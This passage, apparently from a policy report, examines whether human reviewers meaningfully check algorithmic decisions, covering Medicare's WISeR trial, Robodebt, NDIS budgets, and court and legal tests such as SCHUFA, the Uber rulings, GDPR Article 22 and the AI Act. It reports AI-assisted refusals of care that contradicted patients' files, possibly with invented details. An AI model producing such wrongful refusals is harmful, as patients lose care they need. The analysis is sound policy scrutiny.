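The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that firms don't get paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for firms that score at least 85% on CMS's quality measures, 95% for scores from 60% to 84%, and 90% for lower scores.

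For a hypothetical treatment with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 5%, a refusal earns a firm $950 at the highest quality level and $855 at the lowest. A firm that fell from the highest level to the lowest could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more refusals that stand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar criticism, pointing out that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

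CMS argues that the other rules discourage bad refusals. A firm gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, has to cover the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. How well this works depends on how persistent doctors are. If each further review costs the firm $50, and the firm wrongly refuses 100 requests at $950 each:

| Wrongful refusals reversed | Payments kept | Cost of further reviews | Gain to the firm |
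|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $47,500 | $2,500 | $45,000 |
| 90 | $9,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| 95 | $4,750 | $4,750 | $0 |

In this example, wrongful refusals stop being profitable only when doctors get 95% of them reversed. The calculation assumes one resubmission for each reversal and leaves out CMS's stronger penalties, which include withholding all payment and removing a firm from the trial. These penalties could easily outweigh the gain, but only if CMS detects the wrongful refusals. The calculation is not evidence that any firm has acted on this incentive.

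WISeR also has a second approver. When a firm refuses a request and the provider treats the patient anyway, the regional Medicare contractor denies the bill. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the contractor approves or denies a claim according to the reviewing firm's conclusion. The firm therefore has the real authority, although the contractor issues the official denial. The regional contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their own reviews, so their pay doesn't depend on how many claims they refuse. GAO ruled that CMS should have submitted its notice about WISeR to Congress before the trial began, and rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance.

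#### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. It published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages on October 27. The October release includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six firms during the first three months. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters and the replies:

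| Firm | State | What CMS raised | Firm's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
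| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Most of these complaints concern delay and paperwork, which are weak evidence of whether clinicians read the files. Slow decisions can even suggest that they do. But Genzeon's 459 cases were waiting for a letter, so the reviewers may not have caused the delay.

Of the four letters, only the one to Virtix questions the refusals themselves. EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two firms together refused more than 20,000. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, which Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) attributes to missed 72-hour deadlines. A firm can comply with such a plan by deciding faster, which would leave less time for each review.

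CMS chose treatments it considered prone to fraud or overuse, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the decisions were bad. According to Local News Matters, the health department's inspector general had warned that spending on skin substitutes, which are used to cover wounds, rose nearly 700% in two years. But Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the trial, said that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

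The firms could afford careful review. Spending 12 minutes on each of 20,000 refusals would take 4,000 hours. A clinician who reviews refusals for 30 hours a week has 390 hours in three months, so about ten clinicians across the two firms would have been enough. At an assumed $120 an hour, each review would cost $24, a small part of the $950 in the earlier example. If the clinicians had too little time, it was because the firms hired too few of them or couldn't hire enough before the launch. EFF's account of the records doesn't include how many minutes the clinicians spent on each refusal or how often they rejected one the software had suggested.

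The records also show that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and largely untested with providers, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. CMS's rule on clinicians would not have prevented this, because it applies only to refusals. Patients would have lost nothing, but Medicare would have paid for every requested service.

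#### Refusals that don't match the file

The most direct evidence of review quality comes from doctors who compared a refusal with the records they had sent. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer still refused the spinal procedure and gave numbness as the reason. An Arizona doctor recalled requesting a neck injection and receiving a refusal that discussed the middle of the back.

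A clinician who read either file carefully should have caught the mistake. Many doctors suspect that AI invented these details, but a tired person can also misread "no numbness", and both accounts come only from the requesting side. Friese said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations at Humata. In BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, a patient named Magnuson says he learned after a third refusal that AI had made the decision. According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. Magnuson and CMS could both be partly right if a clinician signed his refusal after reading only what the software had written.

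One set of figures suggests that some human reviewers do change the outcome. Healthcare Dive reports EFF's statement, based on a *Washington Post* article, that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore reversed 58% of the initial non-approvals (22 of every 38), which is far from rubber-stamping. The significance of this depends on when they reviewed the requests. If they did so before any decision went out, the clinicians were doing what CMS had promised, but if they did so only after a provider had objected, the first refusals had no proper review. The figures also don't show whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal.

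#### The government's account and the trial's status

CMS denies that WISeR is meant to withhold care. Sutton said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and a CMS spokesperson told reporters that clinicians oversee all AI decisions. CMS also says it audits the firms and measures their accuracy. Its letters to the four firms support part of this account, since they show that officials noticed problems within weeks and demanded fixes.

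But CMS has published little that would let outsiders check the decisions. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter released by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) that there was still no comprehensive data on how the trial was going. The best figures on delay come from a hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures once completed in about two weeks. Undark (2026) cites newspaper investigations that suggest delays and refusals in all six states. As Hanson notes, the released letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

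WISeR was still running in early December 2026 and is due to continue until the end of 2031. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would end its funding, but the bill stalled.

Since July, firms have also been able to exempt providers who made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. This lets reviewers concentrate on other cases. It also means a wrongful refusal can cost a provider more than one payment, because a clinic that makes ten requests doesn't qualify if the firm refuses two.

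### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to look for welfare overpayments. The scheme was in full operation from 2016 to 2019 and took people almost completely out of the process.

The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income on record at the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for the year. When the software had no better data, it divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

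A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, as if the worker had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the worker owes nothing.

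Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would look into such a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt shifted this work to the person under review. The agency told them by letter to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If they didn't reply or could no longer find their payslips, the software used the average and the agency demanded the money.

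The agency had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and this allowed it to send as many as 20,000 letters a week. If an officer needed one hour per case, the old volume would take 11 people working 35 hours a week, and the new one more than 570. The government would have had to pay for those staff to keep the human check at the new volume.

People who had received false debts began to complain publicly in late 2016. Ministers and officials defended the scheme, partly by pointing out that the agency had used averaging for years, but officers had used it as a fallback and with other evidence. Some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled as early as 2017 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge those rulings in court, where a judgment would have been public and binding, and it continued the scheme. In November 2019 it conceded a test case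 in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averages alone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported its findings in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on averaging, and that the proposal ministers approved did not make the problem clear.

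A 2020 settlement refunded about A$750 million, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. The judge who approved it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case because of evidence from the Royal Commission.

Compliance officers would have approved the same debts if they had been instructed to accept an average whenever payslips were missing, so keeping them would not necessarily have prevented all this. Their earlier work was useful because they could collect evidence the software lacked and didn't have to treat the average as proof.

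### Disability budgets by algorithm

Australia is preparing to use an algorithm for another large benefit, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support such as carers, therapy and equipment for more than 700,000 people. Staff now base funding decisions largely on reports from doctors and therapists. Under the new approach, an assessor will interview the person using a standard questionnaire called I-CAN, and a program will calculate a budget from the answers.

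*Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that, according to an internal briefing, staff would have no discretion to change the plans the program generated. The tribunal that hears appeals would no longer be able to set a different amount and could only send the person back for another assessment. If the final system works this way, the official who issues the budget will have only formal authority over the amount.

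A second interview can correct an assessor's mistake, such as misunderstanding how often someone needs help at night. But if the answers were accurate and the formula gives too little for that combination of needs, a new assessment will lead to the same budget. Careful handling of individual cases could not fix such a formula, just as it could not fix Robodebt's averaging rule.

Staff who can't change an amount may also start to alter the information used to calculate it. An assessor who expects the program to give a person too little has a reason to overstate that person's needs slightly. This might help the person, but it would make the records less accurate and hide the fault in the formula from anyone who checked them later.

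The government argues that the change will make funding fairer and more consistent, and spare people the cost of collecting specialists' reports. The argument has merit because two officials can give different budgets to people with the same needs, and families who can afford better reports have an advantage. A formula removes these differences, but it would also treat people with the same answers alike when they differ in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover. Letting staff depart from the formula with written reasons would preserve most of the consistency and show where the formula fails.

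The agency had intended to start in mid-2026. In September, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that the algorithm had still not been validated and that Australia's regulator of medical products had not approved it. She had warned in an earlier article, *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, that taking people out of these decisions would damage lives. This was a prediction, because the algorithm was not yet setting budgets.

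The law has also changed since the December briefing. Hay (2026), in *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?*, describes legislation that changes eligibility, plans and funding, so the final limits on staff may differ from those in the briefing. Some budgets are already shrinking for other reasons, with reductions that began on 1 October and will continue over 12 months (NDIS, *Changes to support budgets from 1 October*, 2026). Anyone who later compares budgets before and after the algorithm will have to separate its effect from these cuts.

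### The conditions of review compared

The systems differ in which conditions of meaningful review are missing or in doubt:

| | Information | Time | Authority to change the result | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Files available, reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average | Yes | Doctors work for the insurer |
| nH Predict | Patients' medical records | Not public | Reportedly limited by a 1% target | Alleged threat of discipline |
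| WISeR | Records sent by the provider | Not public | Yes | Firm earns money from refusals |
| Robodebt | Payslips only if the person sent them | Usually no review | Usually nobody reviewing | No reviewer |
| Disability budgets | Interview and questionnaire | Not yet known | Reportedly none over the amount | Not yet known |

The table omits reviewers' skill because a lack of it was seldom the problem. Cigna's reviewers were doctors, and UnitedHealth says doctors made its coverage decisions too. WISeR requires licensed clinicians. Organisations often point to reviewers' qualifications, perhaps because a rule about them is easy to write and check, but medical training doesn't improve a decision if the doctor never opens the file.

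The remedies also differ. Cigna's doctors needed more time for each claim, but extra time would not help a disability official who is not allowed to change the amount, or a case manager who has to meet a target. In Robodebt, the first remedy was to stop using the averaging rule, because reviewers who had to follow it would have slowed the process without removing the debts.

Better evidence would be easiest to get for WISeR, because the trial is still running and CMS already has the right to audit the firms. CMS could require them to save the software's proposal before a clinician sees it, along with the time the clinician spends and the final decision. Independent doctors could then review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 from the first 20,000 refusals would be enough to estimate the share that were wrongful to within five percentage points.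 The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit does not provide such an estimate.

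## What courts and laws count as a human decision

Many laws set stricter conditions for decisions a machine makes alone than for those a person makes with a machine's help. An organisation may therefore avoid a duty to explain a decision, a duty to hear objections or even an outright ban if it has somebody sign, which takes seconds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists this "regulatory arbitrage" among the ways law already encourages organisations to put a person into the process. Some courts and lawmakers have responded by asking what the person who signs actually does.

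### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

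Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions.

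Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Before the courts examined this limit, it seemed to leave a large gap, as two older analyses reissued in 2025 show. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan because an algorithm recommended it, and notes that one could argue Article 22 doesn't apply. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) reports that the EU's earlier rule on automated decisions had remained a "dead letter" and expects little more from its successor.

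If a bank refuses 1,000 applications a day and an employee spends ten seconds approving each refusal, the work takes less than three hours. If Article 22 is read literally, those approvals would remove all 1,000 applicants' rights under it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other firms scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

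The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ challenged this in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's processing was plainly automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

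The CJEU counted SCHUFA's score as a decision mainly to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Because the score counts as a decision, this type of scoring is illegal unless one of the exceptions covers it. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

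The ruling treats the decision as made before the bank's employee sees the file, so even a careful employee can't make the score lawful if the outcome nearly always follows from it.

The ruling's implications for a bank that runs its own scoring model are less clear. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and a bank that built the model can explain it, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) takes the broad view that the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. That view fits the court's reasoning about outside scores, but the court did not have to rule on an organisation that reviews its own algorithm's proposals.

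The test also treats agreement as a sign of influence. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases even when the judge couldn't see it. Banks might likewise refuse many of the same people without SCHUFA's score. An experiment could distinguish agreement from influence, but a rejected borrower can't run one. A test based on outcomes therefore gives people like OQ a realistic chance of proving their case.

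### The Uber drivers: when the reviewer is symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a more direct question about nominal approval, because Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions to permanently close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for suspicious patterns, and Uber said two members of a specialist team then investigated each case under internal rules. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a Dutch law firm's summary of the first ruling, explains that both had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

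On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that EU guidelines require human review to be more than a symbolic step, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's team in Kraków formally had this authority, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (judgment quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023).

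Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and using that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

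For the other three, the court ruled that Uber had broken Article 22 and had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and the general weight of each factor. The drivers' union ADCU later reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that a court had penalised the company for failing to comply in two drivers' cases.

Of the two Dutch courts that considered the same review procedure, the first relied on Uber's description of it, while the second looked for evidence that it had made a difference. The second approach puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which is sensible because a driver can't know what happened in an office in Kraków. Under that approach, a second reviewer's approval adds little if there is no evidence that either reviewer thought about the case.

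An interview doesn't prove that a person influenced the decision either, since a company could hold a scripted conversation and close the account regardless. But an interview is harder to fake than clicking "approve", and it can bring out facts the software lacks. If a thief used a driver's phone in another city, the account activity might look like fraud until somebody asked the driver.

A much larger penalty against Uber leaves the question of nominal approval open, because the Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence" of human intervention, according to the French regulator in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automatic account closures and poor information for drivers. Uber had temporarily closed accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed some over persistently low ratings. The case began with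 complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities.

The authority therefore did not have to judge whether a reviewer had done enough. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. A fine this large for leaving humans out of the process gives other companies a reason to include one. Whether they add a real reviewer or a symbolic one will depend on how closely regulators examine what that person does.

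### The UK: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The data protection regulator, the ICO, began consulting on its guidance in March. Ministers can make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement.

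The Act makes the test for a human decision clearer, but the test now matters less because companies may make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. The stricter limits remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

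Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that the Act still gives companies an incentive to add a perfunctory reviewer, because a decision with meaningful human involvement doesn't trigger those safeguards. The strength of the incentive depends on how many people would use the safeguards. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 refusals a year. Nominal approval at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. If the lender instead admits that the refusals are automatic, and 5% of applicants ask for a human review that takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 167 hours. If only 0.5% ask, they take 17. When few people object, openly automating the decisions can take less staff time than nominal approval, not counting the time needed to inform everyone.

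Adding a reviewer can also create a legal risk under the Equality Act, which prohibits practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues point out that when a company adds a reviewer to avoid the data protection safeguards, the reviewer may override the algorithm more often for some groups than for others.

They recommend that organisations record whether and why the reviewer agreed with each proposal, and consider written reasons probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping. Reviewers using the Home Office's IPIC tool, who must explain only rejections, would then have to explain approvals too. But written reasons are weaker evidence of real review when an AI can supply them, as it did for most analysts in the farming trial. A note of what the reviewer checked outside the system, such as a telephone call or an original document, would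 be more convincing.

Public bodies may have to give people a human review even when no rule on automated decisions applies. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, points to duties in wider data protection law and other public-sector rules, and calls for review that is timely, competent and meaningful.

### California: understanding, analysis and authority

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

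- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These rules have been in force since January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The duties include notifying people before using the technology, giving them access to information about the decision and, with exceptions, letting them opt out. One exception lets a business refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

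The requirement to analyse other relevant information is the most useful part of the definition. A reviewer who understands the algorithm's summary and has full authority over the decision still doesn't meet the definition if they read only the summary and the file contains other relevant facts. The rules don't specify how a business must prove that its reviewers did this analysis.

### The EU AI Act: a reviewer who is able to intervene

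Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

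High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and decisions on public benefits. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, so a signature doesn't remove them. But a system on the Act's high-risk list isn't treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar argument for the address-finding tool ELITE. The European exemption is narrower, because it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

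Article 14 mainly covers what reviewers are able to do, so a company could comply with much of it even if its reviewers rarely used their powers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* therefore argues that complying with Article 14 does not rule out a solely automated decision under Article 22. A lender might have trained staff, a clear interface and a working override button, and still refuse almost everyone with a low score.

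### US states: a clinician must make the refusal

Several US states have written rules for health insurance after reports such as those about Cigna and UnitedHealth. These rules usually reserve one kind of decision for a qualified person. California's law, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent health professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

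From July 2026, Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In 2026, Washington also added a requirement for clinical review of refusals.

Doctors already signed Cigna's refusals, so these laws will change little unless regulators also check how doctors reach their decisions. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' healthcare themselves, which leaves out many Americans with private coverage.

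### One reviewer under all of these tests

A hypothetical reviewer approves 300 proposals in a working day of seven and a half hours, an average of 90 seconds each, and is allowed to reject any of them. The proposals are loan refusals or, when considering the state insurance laws, refusals of treatment. Nobody has recorded what the reviewer does before approving them.

| Test | Likely result | Fact that could change it |
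|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | An outside agency's score may be an automated decision before the reviewer sees it | Lenders often grant loans despite low scores |
| Amsterdam appeal court | Solely automated, because nothing shows that the review mattered | Interviews, or examples of cases the reviewer investigated |
| UK Act | Uncertain, but the short time and lack of evidence count against the company | Simple files and proof that the reviewer considers them |
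| California privacy rules | Not human involvement if the reviewer reads only the output | The reviewer understands the output and analyses the rest of the file |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system may comply, since the reviewer can reject its output | Missing training, information or a usable way to intervene |
| State insurance laws | A clinician's signature looks compliant, but the review may not be | Records too long for anyone to consider in 90 seconds |

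A reviewer's right to reject any proposal shows only that the reviewer has authority. Ninety seconds might be enough to compare a claim with a weather record but not to read a hospital file, so it is reasonable that none of these tests sets a minimum time. They also set no minimum detection rate, so an organisation can satisfy them without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

Examples of the reviewer changing an outcome would probably help the company in court, because they are evidence that the reviewer has some influence. A lawmaker who wants fewer wrong decisions also needs to know which of the changes were right.

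### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green argues that lawmakers rely on human oversight without checking that it works. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and court cases. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that staff may depart from the algorithm, or require their involvement to be meaningful.

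He finds that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency that faces objections to a biased or inaccurate tool can answer that a person makes the final decision. The tool then goes into use with its faults uncorrected, and the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved its output.

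Human review can fail as a safeguard without persuading anyone to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, but there is some evidence that it does persuade people. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, students chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its estimates, although their adjustments made the predictions worse. In its exemptions, the Department of Homeland Security used human review to justify fewer checks on a tool.

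Green proposes a two-stage process, rather than a ban on government algorithms or a move to let them decide without a reviewer. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is unsuited to the task, even with a reviewer. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

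This shifts the burden in the same direction as the Uber ruling, but before anyone has lost their income. An agency could meet that burden with a trial in which staff handle some cases with the algorithm and some without, or by planting errors in the algorithm's output to see whether staff catch them. It would also have to repeat the test, since reviewers may check less once they are used to the system or the algorithm improves.

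If the proposed rule is strict, it could block a better alternative to bad human decisions, because the existing way of deciding rarely has to pass such a test. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when teams could see a risk score, and a long approval process would have delayed that benefit. Letting agencies run limited trials before full approval would reduce the problem.

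Public approval also works only if the public gets accurate information. Australian ministers approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't make the scheme's legal problem clear. Problems would be harder to hide in published test results than in a description of the process, but someone outside the agency would still need to be able to check the results.

### What individual review can still protect

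Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues identify nine kinds of role that a human in the loop might have. These include correcting mistakes, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, keeping a system working when something goes wrong, and slowing down a process that moves too fast. A person may also be a "warm body", there mainly to preserve a human job.

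These roles suggest a reply to Green. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it, even if that person makes at least as many errors as the algorithm. By listening, that person treats them as somebody whose account matters. The conversation also makes the decision easier to contest, because a reviewer can answer an argument that the form had no space for.

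Unusual cases are another reason. Crootof and colleagues distinguish correcting an error from adapting a decision to a particular situation. An algorithm may apply its rule as intended to a case its designers never considered, such as a claimant who missed a deadline because the office had sent the letter to an address she had fled. A reviewer who wrongly changes more ordinary decisions than they correct might still be the only safeguard for a claimant like her.

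But a person can do these things only by engaging with the case. Someone who approves 300 refusals a day without contacting anybody gives no one a hearing, answers no arguments and probably misses the letter sent to the wrong address. The argument from dignity is therefore a stronger reason to give people a real opportunity to speak to a person than to require a signature on every file. The Amsterdam court's distinction between the driver Uber interviewed and the three it didn't contact fits this reasoning well.

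An office could reserve such conversations for people who object, which would leave reviewers more time for each. But many people don't appeal even when they have a good case, so for the most harmful decisions, an office could contact the person before the decision takes effect, without waiting for an appeal.

Crootof and colleagues object to lawmakers who add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no common position on whether a human or an algorithm should make a given decision, but they recommend specifying what the person is for and regulating the whole system accordingly. A reviewer who listens to claimants needs time and social skill, whereas one who looks for false data needs access to the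 original records. An employee given both jobs and 90 seconds per case is unlikely to do either.

This advice is compatible with much of Green's proposal. An agency that justifies having a reviewer by appealing to dignity could provide evidence that people got a hearing and understood the reasons for the decision, instead of a detection rate. It would then have no basis for claiming that the reviewer also protects people from the algorithm's errors.

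### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer can also serve an organisation by taking the blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a person who had only limited control over the system is blamed for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

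One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system told the valve to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They received much of the blame, although the panel was misleading. A claims reviewer who reads "no qualifying weather event" is in a similar position if the software looked up the wrong postcode and doesn't show which one it used.

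The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear-cut case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash by paying attention. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had created a job that required someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

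Approval work spreads the same risk over thousands of small decisions. If 5% of the 300 daily proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 20% of the errors, the reviewer approves 12 wrong decisions a day, or 2,640 over 220 working days. When one of them causes a scandal, the employer can point to an approval by someone who had the right to reject it. The employee will look careless to an investigator who reads only that file and doesn't check the caseload, which shows that the employer could have predicted the mistake.

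People who control the conditions of review should share responsibility with the person who has the right to decide. Managers who set the caseload and suppliers who choose what appears on the screen can prevent errors that a reviewer can't. This doesn't excuse every reviewer. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds knows that nobody has read the files, and can refuse to sign. A reviewer who checks every file as carefully as the allotted 90 seconds allow is much less to blame.

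## Measured savings in time, money and output

Employers usually keep reviews short to save time, and several organisations have tried to measure how much time their algorithms save. Their figures measure different things, such as the time spent on each case or the number of cases completed. An office can spend less time on each case without completing more cases if staff fill the spare time with other work. It can also complete more cases by hiring people or ordering overtime. Neither figure includes the cost of the software or measures whether decisions got better or worse.

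The source of the saving also matters. An algorithm can save time by finding and summarising the evidence for a case, which may leave the reviewer's check intact. Savings can instead come from the reviewer checking less, or from the organisation removing the reviewer.

Studies seldom separate the time saved by faster preparation from the time saved by shorter checking, but *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) gives some of the figures needed. Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a business and on what terms, took an average of 120 minutes per case by hand. When an AI drafted the assessment and a second AI step criticised it, a case took about 30 minutes, including five to ten for the underwriter's review. If, for example, 100 of the original 120 minutes went on preparation and 20 on judging the case, and the underwriter now spends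 eight minutes on review, faster preparation saves 100 minutes of the underwriter's time and shorter checking saves 12. Removing the underwriter would save only eight more. Some of the reduction in checking may do no harm, since a well-organised file takes less time to judge.

The study puts the saving in labour at $60 to $75 per case, but leaves out queues, exceptions and rework.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

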